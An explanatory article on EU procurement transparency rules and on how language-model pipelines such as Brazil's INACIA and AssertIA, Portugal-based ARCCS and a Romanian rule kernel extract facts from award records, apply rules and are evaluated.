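# Language-model agents that screen public contract awards for breaches of transparency rules

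## Public contract awards, transparency rules and who enforces them

Screening a public contract award means comparing the records of a purchase with the disclosure rules the buyer had to follow and reporting any discrepancies. Auditors and tribunals do this by hand. Public bodies and researchers have begun to try it with language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and with agents, which are language models that choose their own steps in a task, such as searching a register and then opening a contract. How well these programs can screen awards depends first on what the rules require and what written records buyers leave.

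Procurement takes up about 13% of GDP and nearly 30% of government spending in the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, according to the OECD's *Competition and Corruption in Public Procurement* (2026). Public buyers in the European Union spend over €2.6 trillion a year. EU procurement rules cover €600 billion of that, a little under a quarter, according to EU Reporter's *Commission seeks views on the revision of the public procurement directives* (2025). National law governs most of the rest.

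### One purchase, from tender to award notice

Suppose a provincial council wants new equipment and expects to pay about €950,000. The council is the contracting authority, the public body that buys and must follow procurement rules. Its staff first record an estimate of the value, because the estimate determines which rules apply. They then publish a contract notice inviting suppliers to bid, along with tender documents that give the specification and the weighted criteria for choosing a winner. Suppliers upload their bids to an electronic platform, which logs the time of each. A panel checks that the bidders qualify, scores the bids and writes an evaluation report. The council makes its award decision and sends the losing bidders its reasons. In the EU it must then wait, normally for at least ten days, so that a losing bidder can complain before the contract is signed. After that the parties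 sign and date the contract. Finally, the council publishes an award notice, which records who won, at what price and by which procedure. Amendments, invoices and payments add further records for years afterwards.

Award notices for larger EU contracts appear on Tenders Electronic Daily (TED), the online supplement to the EU's Official Journal. The Diputació de Lleida, a provincial council in Catalonia, published an award notice on TED (2026) for contracts worth €952,828.60. The notice lists the points for each award criterion, including eight for transport, and identifies the tribunal that hears complaints, the Tribunal Català de Contractes del Sector Públic. The complaint deadline field contains only the number 15, so a reader has to know that Spanish law counts working days.

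The buyer's name in a notice can also be misleading. TED's *Rekonstrukce veřejného osvětlení ve městě Neveklov* (2026), an award notice for street lighting in a Czech town, lists the buyer's official name as CC Holding, s.r.o., a limited company, but gives its legal type as "Local authority". The company presumably handled the purchase for the town, so anyone who searches for the town's purchases by buyer name alone could miss this one.

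Countries differ in how much of the procurement record they make public. In *Repository of existing projects on transparency in public procurement*, da Rosa (2023) collected answers from 26 EU member states for the EU's Publications Office. Of these states, 92% publish award notices, 88% publish contract notices, 73% publish tender documents and 42% publish information on who competed. The start and end of a purchase are therefore mostly public, but outsiders will find it much harder to follow what happened in between.

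### What the buyer must disclose

The main EU text is *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014). It applies only to contracts whose estimated value reaches a threshold, which the European Commission resets every two years to stay in line with a World Trade Organization agreement. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2152* (2025) sets the thresholds for 2026 and 2027 at €5,404,000 for building works, €140,000 for supplies and services that central government buys, and €216,000 for those that regional and local bodies buy. *Public procurement thresholds for 2026-2027*, a guide by the law firm Arthur Cox, lists a threshold of €750,000 for social and certain other services. A checker needs the figure for the right year, because a town's €218,000 laptop order would have been below the €221,000 threshold if put out to tender in December 2025, but above the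 new threshold a month later.

Above the threshold an authority must normally advertise the contract and let suppliers compete. A direct award, in which it gives the contract to a supplier without an open competition, is lawful only on the grounds that the European Parliament and Council listed in Article 32. Three matter most in practice:

- an earlier competition drew no suitable bids, and the authority has not substantially changed the terms since;
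- only one supplier can do the work, for technical reasons or because it holds exclusive rights;
- extreme urgency leaves no time for a competition, and the authority neither could have foreseen the events behind it nor caused them.

*Article 50 Contract award notices* (2018) requires the authority to send an award notice within 30 days after concluding the contract. The European Parliament and Council annexed a list of what the notice must contain, including the date the contract was concluded, the award criteria, and the number of tenders received, with separate counts for small firms and foreign bidders. If the authority awarded the contract directly, the notice must also include the justification for doing so.

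Article 84 also requires the buyer to write a report on each procedure, recording whom it rejected and why, why it chose the winner, any conflicts of interest it detected, and, for a direct award, the circumstances that justified one. The Commission and national authorities can ask for this report, but the directive doesn't oblige the buyer to publish it. A program working from public data may therefore never have access to the document most likely to settle whether an award was lawful.

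These duties have exceptions that can look like breaches. An authority that has signed a framework agreement, which fixes terms for a series of later orders, need not send a separate notice for each order. An authority may also withhold details that would harm a supplier's legitimate commercial interests. Concessions, where the supplier earns its money by running a service such as a car park, fall under a different directive. For these, the authority has 48 days to send an award notice, counted from the award and not from the conclusion of the contract, according to the text in Better Regulation's *Article 32 Concession award notices* (2014).

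National law often covers contracts below the EU thresholds. In da Rosa's survey, six countries, among them Italy, Spain and Portugal, had no minimum value for publication, while Denmark and the Netherlands used the EU thresholds. About a fifth of the countries had sanctions for buyers who failed to register their data, and 12% had no enforcement mechanism. Lithuania enforces publication by not letting buyers pay under a contract they have not published.

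In Ukraine, the data for a whole purchase accumulate in one national system, ProZorro, which outsiders can query without waiting for the buyer to file a summary. Under the EU directive, by contrast, a buyer runs its purchase on whatever platform its country provides and reports the result in a notice. Civil society groups, expert associations and the government jointly developed ProZorro as an open-source system in 2014. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* reports that its public analytics module has 49 dashboards covering every stage of procurement, and that ProZorro's analytics have over 30,000 users a year.

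On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed a single regulation to replace the directive and its two sister directives. National Law Review's *EU Public Procurement Act* gives the end of 2027 as the political target for concluding negotiations. The 2014 rules stand until a new law applies. The proposal would cut the number of procedures from five to three, according to the Commission's *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules*. An earlier draft of the Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* also proposes wider publication duties over the whole life of a contract, and says that data gaps and poor data quality hamper the prevention of corruption.

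### Three kinds of breach

A breach of transparency rules is a failure to publish, justify or disclose what procurement law requires, such as a late or missing award notice. Screening depends on the kind of evidence that would prove a breach.

Some breaches can be detected from dates and other data fields. The clearest example is a late award notice, which the buyer sends more than 30 days after concluding the contract. The Publications Office then has up to five days to publish the notice, so a program that uses the publication date instead of the sending date can report a breach that didn't happen. For example, if a council concludes a contract on 1 June, sends the notice on 1 July and sees it published on 6 July, the council has complied even though the gap to publication is 35 days.

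Other breaches are omissions, such as publishing no award notice or giving no justification for a direct award. To prove that a notice is missing, a checker needs some other sign that the contract exists, such as a payment or an entry in a national register, and must then rule out innocent explanations. The contract may be below the threshold or an order under a framework agreement, or the notice may be published under another buyer's name, as with the Czech street lights. An empty search result is weak evidence that a document is missing, and weaker still where the law lets the buyer keep the document in its own files.

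The remaining breaches take judgement to identify. An authority may publish everything on time but give a bad justification for a direct award. For example, it may claim unforeseeable urgency when it had let an old contract run out, or claim that only one company could supply the software when others could have. Direct awards to a company that the authority controls raise similar questions. EU law allows them if, among other conditions, the company does more than 80% of its work for the authority, and people can disagree about what counts towards the 80%. Case C-692/23 before the EU's Court of Justice concerned that condition, and Mondaq's *Horizon scanner energy planning infrastructure and construction February 2026 public procurement* (2026) covers the case.

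Award data also may not show whether a buyer broke the rules by splitting a purchase to stay under a threshold. Suppose a town places three orders for office furniture within four months, at €90,000 each. Every order is below the €216,000 threshold, but the total of €270,000 is above it. A computer can easily find this pattern. But the directive forbids subdividing a purchase to escape the rules unless objective reasons justify it, so the answer depends on whether the town had one need or three. If a flood ruined the furniture bought in the first order, the third order could meet a separate need, but the award data would not mention the flood.

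### Red flag, verdict and finding

A screening system has to distinguish between red flags, breaches and corruption, which people often confuse. A red flag is a feature of an award that makes a breach or corruption more likely without proving it. The standard example is a tender with a single bidder. The share of such tenders in the EU rose from around 23.5% in 2011 to over 40% in 2021, according to European Court of Auditors figures that the OECD cites. Corruption may explain part of that, but so may a small pool of suppliers, a remote location or an over-complicated specification. The OECD also cites Italian data in which common indicators, such as the type of procedure and the number of bidders, had little predictive power by themselves. Detection improved once researchers added information on subcontracting, geographic concentration and the details of the tender.

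A verdict is the system's statement that a given rule was or was not broken: "notice sent 44 days after conclusion; Article 50 breached". It is a stronger claim than a red flag, because it applies a rule to facts, and it can be wrong about either. A finding is a conclusion that an authorised person or body adopts and answers for. If an auditor checks the two dates against the signed contract, asks the council for its explanation and then puts the 44 days in a signed audit report, that is a finding. (A flag, without the "red", is only the system's signal that someone should look at an award.)

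### Who checks, and what they can order

No single body polices transparency. Powers differ from country to country, but the usual division in Europe looks like this.

| Who | What starts a check | What they can order |
|---|---|---|
| Review body (a tribunal or board that decides complaints about procurement procedures) | A complaint, usually from a losing or excluded supplier | Suspension of the procedure, annulment of decisions; in some systems damages or the end of an unlawful direct award |
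| Audit institution (an independent examiner of government spending) | Its own audit plan | Often nothing binding, only reports and recommendations; some courts of accounts can block contracts or fine officials |
| Procurement regulator | Monitoring, tips, referrals | Varies from guidance to fines |
| Competition authority or prosecutor | Suspected collusion or bribery | Fines on firms; criminal charges |
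| Journalists and citizens | Public data, leaks, document requests | Nothing, though they can publish and refer a case to those who can |

The review body has the strongest powers but the least time to use them. Under EU rules on remedies, a member state may set a deadline for seeking to undo an unlawful direct award of 30 days after the buyer publishes an award notice containing its reasons. Without such a notice, the deadline can still fall six months after the contract is concluded. If the notice is missing, a competitor may therefore learn of the contract only when it is too late to challenge it.

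A review body also depends on somebody complaining. Mondaq's *Horizon scanner energy planning infrastructure and construction January 2026 public procurement* (2026) summarises a dispute over a contract awarded without a prior notice, in which the challenger already held a contract on the same restoration project and so was well placed to spot the award. Most direct awards have no such observer, and a tender with one bidder has no losing bidder, so often nobody has a reason to contest the awards that most deserve scrutiny.

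Audit institutions can act without a complaint, but they have too few staff. Portugal's court of audit examines purchases before, during and after the award, which the OECD says takes extensive staff and money. According to the OECD, the screening tool used by Brazil's federal comptroller analysed nearly 191,000 purchases in 2023 and triggered 203 audits, or about one for every 940 purchases. Prosecutors and competition authorities act only on suspicion of something worse than poor disclosure. An award that is merely late or thinly justified can easily go unreviewed by any of these bodies.

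Publishing more data has not closed that gap. In its call for evidence on the reform, *Verzoek om input* (2025), the European Commission acknowledges that transparency has increased but corruption risks and data gaps remain. Somebody still has to read what buyers publish, and developers now hope to hand this work to language models.

### Language models, agents and how to score them

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Given an award notice and a question, it writes an answer. It can read Czech notices as readily as English ones and doesn't need a separate program for every form. It can also give wrong answers that sound as confident as correct ones.

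An agent is a language model that developers connect to tools, such as a search engine, a register or a calculator, and that decides at each step what to do next and when to stop. This helps when a notice is missing and the next place to look depends on what the last search found. It also means that two runs on the same award may follow different paths.

Retrieval means searching a document store and giving the model only the passages found. Procurement files run to hundreds of pages and the law to hundreds more, so some selection is hard to avoid. If the search misses the clause that excuses a late notice, the model cannot take it into account.

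Precision and recall measure how well a screening system separates awards in breach from the rest. Precision is the share of flagged awards that are in breach, and recall is the share of awards in breach that the system flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 awards are in breach, and a system flags 60 awards, 40 of which are in breach. Its precision is 40 out of 60, or 67%, and its recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%. The base rate, which is the share of all awards that are in breach, is 5%. The false-alarm rate, which is the share of compliant awards that the system wrongly flags, is 20 out of 950, or about 2%. There is usually a trade-off between precision and recall. In this example, a system that flagged every award would have perfect recall but a precision of 5%.

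## How a language-model agent checks an award

To check an award, a program has to collect the records, turn them into text, pick out facts such as dates and names, link those facts to records held elsewhere, find the applicable rule, compare the facts with it and write up the result. A mistake at one step usually passes unnoticed into the next. Language models can help with every step, but developers tend to write ordinary code for some, and few systems are agents throughout. More often, a fixed program runs the steps in order and lets the model choose its own searches in one or two of them.

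In an invented example, a regional hospital authority in the EU awards a €480,000 contract for maintaining its patient-records software to the company that wrote the software, without inviting other bids. The authority decides on the award on 3 February 2026 and concludes the contract on 3 March, and the award notice appears on TED on 30 March. A checker has to determine whether the notice was on time and whether the authority gave an adequate reason for not inviting other bids.

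### Collecting the records

The agent starts with a notice number or a buyer's name and should collect every available document on the purchase, along with each document's date and version. *Formalising Bidder-Experience Verification in Public Procurement* (Orjan, 2026) describes how this could work in Romania. A program would query the national procurement platform, download every attachment and store each file with its source, publication date and hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file.

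The agent needs to check which version of the tender documents applies, because buyers sometimes amend them. A formal correction can replace earlier terms, whereas an answer to a bidder's question normally only clarifies them. An agent that has the original documents but not the correction will quote the text accurately but apply terms that are no longer in force.

Some published notices shouldn't be in the collection, such as those from anyone other than a lawful buyer. In *TED data transparency using AI*, Dowey presents a trial by the EU's Publications Office, which runs TED, that included filters for these notices. The filters looked for gibberish and words such as "Test", and checked the buyer against an approved list.

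The documents an agent can collect also depend on who runs it. An outsider looking up the hospital's purchase may find little beyond the award notice, because there was no competition and so no tender documents were published. An auditor can also get the signed decision, the contract and the hospital's internal report on the procedure.

### Reading scans

Many procurement files are scanned images, which optical character recognition (OCR) can convert to text. In *INACIA*, Pereira, Assumpcao and colleagues (2024) describe a two-stage method they built for Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts (TCU), the country's federal audit institution. An open-source tool first tries to extract any text the file already contains. If it finds no characters, the program sends the file to a commercial OCR service.

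The rule sends a file to the OCR service only if it contains no characters, so it would miss a file with a typed cover sheet and twenty scanned pages. The later steps would then work from the cover sheet alone. Pereira and colleagues also measured the share of invalid characters in each extracted text as a sign of poor quality, but missing pages don't produce invalid characters. Comparing the number of pages with the amount of text would catch more of these cases.

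Layout causes other errors. A tool that reads straight across a two-column page mixes sentences from both columns, and a table can lose the link between a price and its heading. OCR can also confuse similar characters. A simple date check could catch some of these errors. For example, if the hospital's conclusion date were misread as 3 May, the contract would be dated after the notice announcing it, and a line of code could reject that. The same check would miss 3 March misread as 8 March, because 8 March is also a plausible date.

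### Extracting the fields

In the extraction step, the model uses the text to fill in a form with the buyer, supplier, value, procedure and dates. INACIA's form had 23 fields of basic information, and its developers explained each one to the model. The model first received only the opening two pages of the main document, where most of the answers usually are. If anything was still missing, the program ran searches that the developers had written in advance and gave the model the passages it found. Because the model did not choose what to look for at this stage, Pereira and colleagues call it a tool within the pipeline rather than an agent.

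Wagner, Inchauspe and Sams (2025), in *Building Useful & Usable AI*, trained a model specifically to extract information from contracts, as part of an anti-corruption programme called HackCorruption. They used around 100 contracts, each paired with a human-written summary, so that the model would learn to produce summaries in the same layout. Further processing is meant to remove hallucinations, or details the model invents, but Wagner and colleagues warn that some contracts may still need manual checks.

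A program can catch an invented detail by searching for it in the source and not finding it. A real value in the wrong field is harder to detect. Both of the hospital's dates are real, and a model filling in a field named "award date" could reasonably choose either. Numbers in the source can also be misread. Spanish notices write ninety thousand euros as 90.000,00, and a program that expects English punctuation may read this as 90 euros, or as 9 million if it deletes the punctuation. Either error puts the contract on the wrong side of a threshold or close to it.

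Muñoz Plá (2025), in *A Decade of Public Procurement in Spain*, documents a real name recorded in the wrong field. He built a dataset of about 97,000 records from Spain's official state gazette for 2014 to 2024, using no language model, only a scraper, a program that extracts data from web pages by their layout. His ranking of contractors wrongly included the Tribunal Administrativo Central de Recursos Contractuales, which hears appeals over central-government contracts. Muñoz Plá attributes the error to complex page layouts in some types of notice. Award notices commonly name the body that hears complaints, as the Lleida notice does, so the scraper probably took the name from there.

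To an agent that screens awards using this dataset, a tribunal would appear to be winning contracts from the same buyers whose disputes it decides, which would be a serious conflict of interest. If the agent looked up the tribunal and its decisions, it would confirm that the tribunal exists and rules on complaints against those buyers, making the false lead look stronger. Only the original notices would show that other companies won the contracts. The data also undercount those companies' awards, which could hide a buyer's dependence on one of them.

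A language model would probably avoid this mistake, since it can use the heading above a name as well as the name itself. It could still get a record wrong, so the same safeguards apply to either kind of program. Code can reject any record whose supplier is on a list of known tribunals, and the system can reopen the original notice before it flags an award.

Missing data also causes problems. About 6% of Muñoz Plá's records don't give the procedure, so a search for direct awards could miss some. He also deleted 1,475 records with an awarded value under €1,000, which he describes as extraction errors or negligible contracts. Deleting them is sensible for studying the market, but a checker would want to know which were large contracts with a misread price.

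### Matching companies and contracts

The agent then has to match the extracted names to the right entries in other registers. A company register may show who owns the supplier, a payment register may show a contract that has no notice, and older award notices may include the previous contract. For the hospital, the most useful match would be the original software development contract, because it may determine who owns the source code.

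Small differences in spelling are easy to handle. Muñoz Plá merged "ADIF - Presidencia" with "Adif Presidencia.", two versions of the same buyer's name, by standardising capitals and punctuation. Dowey lists harder cases, in which information about a company is incomplete or several companies have the same name. The Publications Office's trial loaded company data into a knowledge graph, a database of companies, people, contracts and the links between them, so that a user could trace ownership.

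A matching program can wrongly merge two companies that share a name, which can make a small supplier seem to win all of a buyer's contracts. It can also treat one company or buyer as several and miss a real pattern. For example, a town that places three furniture orders under three spellings of its own name may not appear to have split a purchase. Registration numbers are much safer to match on than names when both registers have them. When they don't, a model can propose likely matches from addresses and descriptions, but the system should label them as guesses so that later steps don't treat them as facts.

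### Finding the applicable rule

A program can search the law each time it checks an award, as INACIA did, or convert the law into a list of requirements beforehand. OptiGov, a research project at the University of Lisbon, built such a list into ARCCS, its Automated Regulatory Compliance Checking System. One module splits a regulation into articles, paragraphs and sub-paragraphs. For each piece, it extracts who must do what and under which conditions, and keeps a reference to the source text. It then merges duplicates and drops passages that impose no duty, such as definitions.

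Dropping definitions shortens the list, but the outcome of a case can depend on a definition. For example, a definition determines whether the hospital's contract is a service contract or a concession, and the two have different deadlines for the award notice.

A separate ARCCS module compares the list with the document being checked. It scores each passage from 0 to 1 for relevance to a requirement and uses only passages that reach a set cut-off. If the sentence that explains the hospital's direct award falls just below the cut-off, the model assesses the award without it.

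An extracted rule can also be wrong. OptiGov tested ARCCS on twelve procurement rules from its extracted version of Directive 2014/24/EU, and one of them treats the directive's value threshold as a maximum contract amount, so any contract above it counts as a violation. In the directive, the threshold only determines when the EU rules apply. Under OptiGov's version, the hospital would break the law simply by signing a contract for more than €216,000. The answer key for the test contained the same mistake, so a model earned full marks for applying the wrong rule. Someone who knows procurement law has to review each extracted rule before a system applies it to thousands of awards.

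### Tests for code and tests for a model

Once a system has the facts and the rule, it can compare them. Some comparisons are simple calculations, and others require somebody to weigh an argument.

| Test | Best done by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the value reach the threshold for that year and type of buyer? | Code | The figures are fixed and change on known dates |
| Did the buyer send the notice in time? | Code | It takes one subtraction |
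| Is a required field empty? | Code, then a look at the original notice | Extraction may have lost the value |
| Is this supplier the same company as one in another register? | Code where both give a registration number; otherwise a model suggests matches | Names vary |
| Did the buyer split one purchase into several? | Code finds the orders, a model compares their descriptions, a person decides | Separate needs can justify separate orders |
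| Is the stated ground for a direct award adequate? | A model gathers evidence and drafts an assessment, a person decides | The answer depends on reasons and alternatives |

Code gives the same answer every time, and anyone can inspect it. A language model may also do the subtraction correctly, but using one for this has no advantage.

The deadline test for the hospital needs the day the parties concluded the contract, *c*, and the day the hospital sent the notice, *s*. The notice is on time if *s* − *c* is at most 30 days. Public data may contain only the publication date, *p*. Even with the five days allowed for publication, code can still decide most cases:

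- if *p* − *c* is 30 days or less, the notice was on time;
- if *p* − *c* is between 31 and 35 days, the program needs the sending date;
- if *p* − *c* is more than 35 days, the notice was late, unless the Publications Office overran its five days.

From 3 March to 30 March is 27 days, so the hospital met the deadline whatever the exact sending date. If the extraction step had entered the decision date, 3 February, as *c*, the count would be 55 days and the same correct code would report a breach. The error would not be visible in the arithmetic. In a competitive procedure, identical decision and conclusion dates would be a warning sign, because they leave no room for the ten-day wait. Checking for them would be of little use here, because a direct award may involve no such wait.

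If the contract were a concession, 3 February would be the right date to count from, because the hospital would have 48 days from the award to send the notice. A notice published on 30 March would then be late. Assuming the Publications Office kept to its five days, the hospital would have sent it on 25 March at the earliest, 50 days after the award. A program therefore has to keep track of what each date stands for and what kind of contract it is checking until the final comparison.

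### Testing the reason for having no competition

Suppose the hospital's notice justifies the direct award on the ground that only one supplier can do the work for technical reasons. Its one-sentence explanation is that the supplier developed the system and has the knowledge needed to maintain it. Code can confirm that the ground exists in law and that the explanation field isn't empty, but it can't tell whether the explanation supports the ground.

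An agent would start by retrieving the full text of the ground. Under Article 32 of the directive, the ground applies only if no reasonable alternative or substitute exists and the lack of competition doesn't result from the buyer drawing up its requirements too narrowly. The agent would then compare the hospital's sentence with each condition. In that sentence, the hospital explains why this supplier can do the work, but it doesn't say whether anyone else could, and it doesn't mention alternatives.

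The agent's next steps depend on what it can search. It might look for other hospitals with the same software and find two that pay other companies to maintain it. This is evidence against the hospital, but it isn't conclusive, because the other hospitals may run an older version that is easier to service. The agent might also look for the original development contract and find that the hospital let the supplier keep the source code. It should then report that it is a legal question whether a buyer can rely on a shortage of suppliers that its own earlier contract helped to create.

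A system should separate whether the hospital published an adequate justification from whether the direct award was lawful. It can largely settle the first question from the notice. But the hospital may have asked five companies in November and been refused by all of them, in which case the award could be lawful despite the poor explanation. If the system has no access to the hospital's files, it can't determine whether the award was lawful and should report that.

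A model can also pass an award because of an argument the buyer never made. Models are trained on many justifications for direct awards and can easily write a better one than the hospital did, for example that only the developer can lawfully alter the code, and then attribute it to the hospital. One safeguard is to require the model to quote the exact sentence from the buyer's documents for every reason it relies on, and to use code to check that the sentence appears there.

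### Whether the code or the model makes the decision

Orjan proposes what he calls a rule kernel, a block of ordinary code that makes the decision, while AI only helps to extract and organise the information. His paper deals with bidders' experience and not with award notices, but the design would carry over. A buyer may require companies to have completed a certain value of similar work within, say, the last 36 months. The kernel goes through a bidder's past contracts line by line and calculates how much of each line counts:

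counted value = line value × similar work (0 or 1) × within the period (0 or 1) × accepted by the client (0 or 1) × bidder's share (0 to 1)

If the bidder had a 40% share in a €100,000 line of qualifying work, the line counts as €40,000. It counts as zero if the client accepted the work a month before the period began. The kernel then selects the best permitted set of properly documented contracts and compares their total with the buyer's threshold.

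The kernel has four possible results. SAFE means that the bidder reaches the threshold even under the worst of the plausible readings the user defined in advance, and that the evidence has no important conflict. CONDITIONAL means that the result depends on a gap the bidder may still be able to fill, or that the bidder passes on the main reading but not on the worst one. FAIL means that the bidder has too little experience or that there is a defect nobody can lawfully cure. UNRESOLVED means that missing or contradictory information prevents a reliable calculation. Doubtful values, such as a price that the OCR could barely read, go to a person before the kernel runs.

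Orjan tried this on one real Romanian case, which he anonymised. The buyer had divided the purchase into three lots, each with its own threshold. The bidder's experience was 4.7 times the lowest threshold, or 3.7 times under the worst plausible reading. The highest threshold was 1.7 times the lowest, so all three lots came out as SAFE. When he removed an essential confirmation from the file, the result changed to CONDITIONAL, as it should. These tests show that the code follows its own rules, but not how it would perform on other purchases, and Orjan doesn't claim otherwise. He hasn't built the OCR or the extraction, and people decided by hand which work counted as similar before the kernel received the data.

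A rule kernel is limited because it takes "similar work", the contestable part of the rule, as a ready-made 0 or 1. If a language model supplied that number, the model would in effect decide many cases, but the output would look like the result of a fixed calculation. The same would happen in the hospital's case if a model set "adequate justification" to 0 and code turned that into a breach. A kernel is only safer if it shows which inputs are facts from a document and which are a person's or a model's opinion.

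In ARCCS, the model makes the decision itself, labelling each requirement Compliant, Non-Compliant, Insufficient Information or Human Required. Human Required applies when the evidence is ambiguous or contradictory, or when the system's confidence is below a set level (70% in OptiGov's experiments). The system estimates its own confidence, so answers scored at 70% are not necessarily right 70% of the time.

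This approach needs much less preparation than a kernel, and it can at least attempt questions that nobody knows how to write as code. But OptiGov's procurement test didn't include any such questions. Its twelve rules concern amounts, duplicate notices, and the order and timing of events, such as a rule that no award may come before publication. OptiGov produced the correct answers with simple code, which could have done all the checking without error, whereas the models it tested raised some false alarms. The test is evidence that models can follow rules about dates and sequences, but it isn't a good reason to use them for that.

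A kernel is clearly better for checking the hospital's dates. If it received two possible conclusion dates, one that made the notice on time and one that made it late, it would return UNRESOLVED and someone would check the contract. A model making the whole decision might do the same, or it might pick a date and explain its choice convincingly. The only kernel that could be written for the hospital's justification is a checklist of the conditions in Article 32, which the model has to address one by one.

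### Writing the verdict

In the last step, the agent writes up the results so that someone else can check them. It should give two separate verdicts for the hospital. The verdict on the deadline could read: "The hospital met the deadline. It concluded the contract on 3 March 2026 and published the notice on 30 March, 27 days later. The limit under Article 50 is 30 days." Each date would link to the page it came from. In the verdict on the justification, the agent would quote the hospital's sentence, state the condition it fails to address, mention the two other hospitals, and list what the checker still needs, such as the hospital's record of any market research.

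A link lets the reader find a passage quickly, but the passage may not support the claim. For example, a model can cite a real page of the contract for a date that means something else on that page. Verdicts are also less useful if nobody can reconstruct them later. Orjan would keep the version of the rules, the hashes of the files, every item it counted or excluded, and the reason for each human correction. When a reviewer changes something, it would create a new version of the decision and keep the old one, so a company or court that challenges the result can see who changed what.

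### INACIA, from complaint to recommendation

INACIA is the best-documented pipeline of this kind in an audit institution. It is now dated, because Pereira and colleagues developed it with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

The Brazilian court runs its own audits and investigates complaints about the use of federal money. INACIA dealt with complaints, so a person had pointed to a suspected problem before the system started. An auditor who receives a complaint writes an "instruction", a document that sets out the facts and the law and proposes a decision to the court's judges. Pereira and colleagues estimate that each instruction takes about 30 hours and costs about $1,750, and that there are around 2,000 suitable cases a year. INACIA produced a draft in under 20 minutes for about $10, excluding any human review.

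After reading the files and filling in the basic information, the model listed the complainant's allegations and requests. It then tested whether the court should hear the case at all. There are five criteria:

- the complainant is entitled to file;
- the matter is within the court's jurisdiction;
- there is enough evidence;
- the case is of public interest;
- the complaint is clearly written.

Here the model worked as an agent, taking one criterion at a time and writing its own search queries. It ran them on the case files and the court's past decisions, internal codes, and collection of statutes and federal law. For example, to decide whether a complainant was entitled to file, it could search the court's rules on who may file and then the case file for the complainant's status. The search engine found passages that shared words with the query, and a model tuned for Brazilian Portuguese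 reordered them by relevance. Finally, the language model wrote a paragraph explaining how the passages supported its answer.

If the agent found no evidence that a criterion was met, it concluded that the criterion was not met. A poor search could therefore lead it to reject a valid complaint. Orjan's UNRESOLVED would be a better label for those cases.

Pereira and colleagues argue that auditors can follow INACIA's reasoning even when its conclusion is wrong. Their own example gives some reason to doubt this. The model found that a complaint about an auction by Brazil's federal environmental agency was of public interest because the alleged irregularities, if proven, might cause financial damage, restrict competition, lead to poor performance, amount to fraud or undermine a public policy. That reasoning would apply to almost any procurement complaint, so an auditor could read it and still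 not know which of these risks the auction presented.

The court can intervene quickly if delay would cause harm. INACIA controlled this decision on urgency more tightly, using two fixed rules. A case was not urgent if the parties had already signed a contract, because the court could no longer stop it from taking effect. It was also not urgent if the purchase had been delayed, suspended or cancelled, because the purchase was not about to go ahead. The model checked the documents for either condition, ordinary code made the decision, and the model then wrote the explanation.

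Even so, the decision depended on the model reading the files correctly. A draft contract looks much like a signed one, and if the model mistook a draft for a signed contract, the code would reject urgency while the court could still act. INACIA searched for the Portuguese phrase for "draft contract" and set those documents aside, except in cases with fewer than five documents, where it considered all of them and the model had to identify the drafts itself.

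To assess the merits, the model alternated between reasoning and searching, and classified each allegation as grounded in law, not grounded in law or inconclusive. It then gave the whole case one of the same three labels, with no fixed rule for combining the individual ones. The last step assembled all of this into recommendations that the auditor could accept or reject.

### How Pereira and colleagues scored it

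Pereira and colleagues evaluated only those final recommendations. They chose 122 closed cases from 2019 to 2022 that alleged violations of one procurement law and included an analysis of urgency. Auditors had already written an instruction for each case, so the researchers could compare INACIA's text with a human one.

GPT-4 extracted the auditors' conclusions from these instructions to create the reference labels. A senior researcher checked 30 randomly chosen cases and found no errors. GPT-4 then turned the auditor's recommendations into a checklist and marked which items also appeared in INACIA's version. It also made a checklist from INACIA's text and marked which items appeared in the auditor's. The two comparisons gave a mean precision of 0.592, a mean recall of 0.401 and a mean F1 of 0.429, where F1 is a combined score that is low if either of the other two is low. F1 ranged from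 0 to 0.933 across cases.

These precision and recall scores measure how much two texts overlap, unlike those in the earlier example with 1,000 awards. A precision of 0.592 doesn't mean that 59% of INACIA's suspicions were correct, and readers can't work out from the evaluation how many breaches it detected or missed. The paper is also unclear about which score is which, because its discussion of the results describes both as the share of the auditor's points that appeared in INACIA's draft.

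Overlap can be a poor guide to whether a recommendation is right. One published checklist has five items: check that the complaint is admissible, consider joining it to a related case, decide whether to refuse the emergency measure, inform the complainant and consider closing the file. If each item counts equally, a draft that omits informing the complainant loses as many points as one that gets the emergency measure wrong. INACIA's score would also fall if it differed from an auditor who was mistaken, or if it included a valid point that the auditor left out.

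Using GPT-4 throughout is another weakness. The model helped write the drafts, extracted the reference labels, made the checklists and did the marking, so it may have overlooked the same things each time. Pereira and colleagues had an auditor look at five examples with very low or very high scores, and the auditor agreed with the scores, but this is weak evidence about the cases in the middle, where the average lies. At most, the results show that INACIA's drafts moderately resembled the auditors' work and often left out things that the auditors included.

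### What the Brazilian court uses now

The court no longer tries to produce an instruction without human involvement. *ASSERTIA*, a paper by Mitchell, Leite and colleagues at the court, reports a six-month trial in which a first prototype had to process cases with no human intervention. The prototype wrote instructions that matched the human ones in up to 40% of cases, but the paper doesn't explain what counted as a match. The court concluded that people had to be involved throughout and discarded the prototype.

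Mitchell and colleagues don't name the prototype, but it was almost certainly INACIA. TCU selected a consortium of NeuralMind and Terranova for the contract (*Resultado da Seleção ETEC de Instrução Assistida por Inteligência Artificial*), and the same two companies developed INACIA with university researchers. Mitchell is also a co-author of the INACIA paper.

The replacement is AssertIA, which the court released to auditors as a pilot in March 2025. Jornal Panorama Minas reports that the court presented it at a 2026 conference of Brazilian audit courts as a tool that supports auditors' decisions by reading documents, identifying legal grounds and searching case law. Court staff also have a general assistant, ChatTCU, which can search case law and internal rules. TCU (2025) states that ChatTCU's answers on these subjects always cite the original passages, so that staff can check the answers.

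AssertIA consists of virtual rooms for different kinds of case. The room for complaints has separate agents for extracting allegations, drafting the analysis of urgency and drafting the legal argument, among other tasks. The agents can open only documents the auditor has authorised. The system produces a summary and a timeline with links to the relevant pages of the case file, and the auditor decides which part of the instruction to work on next.

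The auditor also has to write down their own view before an agent drafts the text. In one example, an auditor states that a tender's requirement to own an asphalt plant is unreasonable, and the drafting agent uses the case documents to write a legal argument for that position. With INACIA, the auditor also had the final say, but only after the system had drafted its recommendations. Asking for the auditor's view first makes it harder to accept a draft without thinking. But an agent that argues for whatever the auditor believes won't correct an auditor who is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues plan a feature in which two agents use precedents to argue opposite sides of an allegation before the auditor decides. So far they report time savings of more than 20% on most tasks tested, but no figures on whether the instructions have become more accurate.

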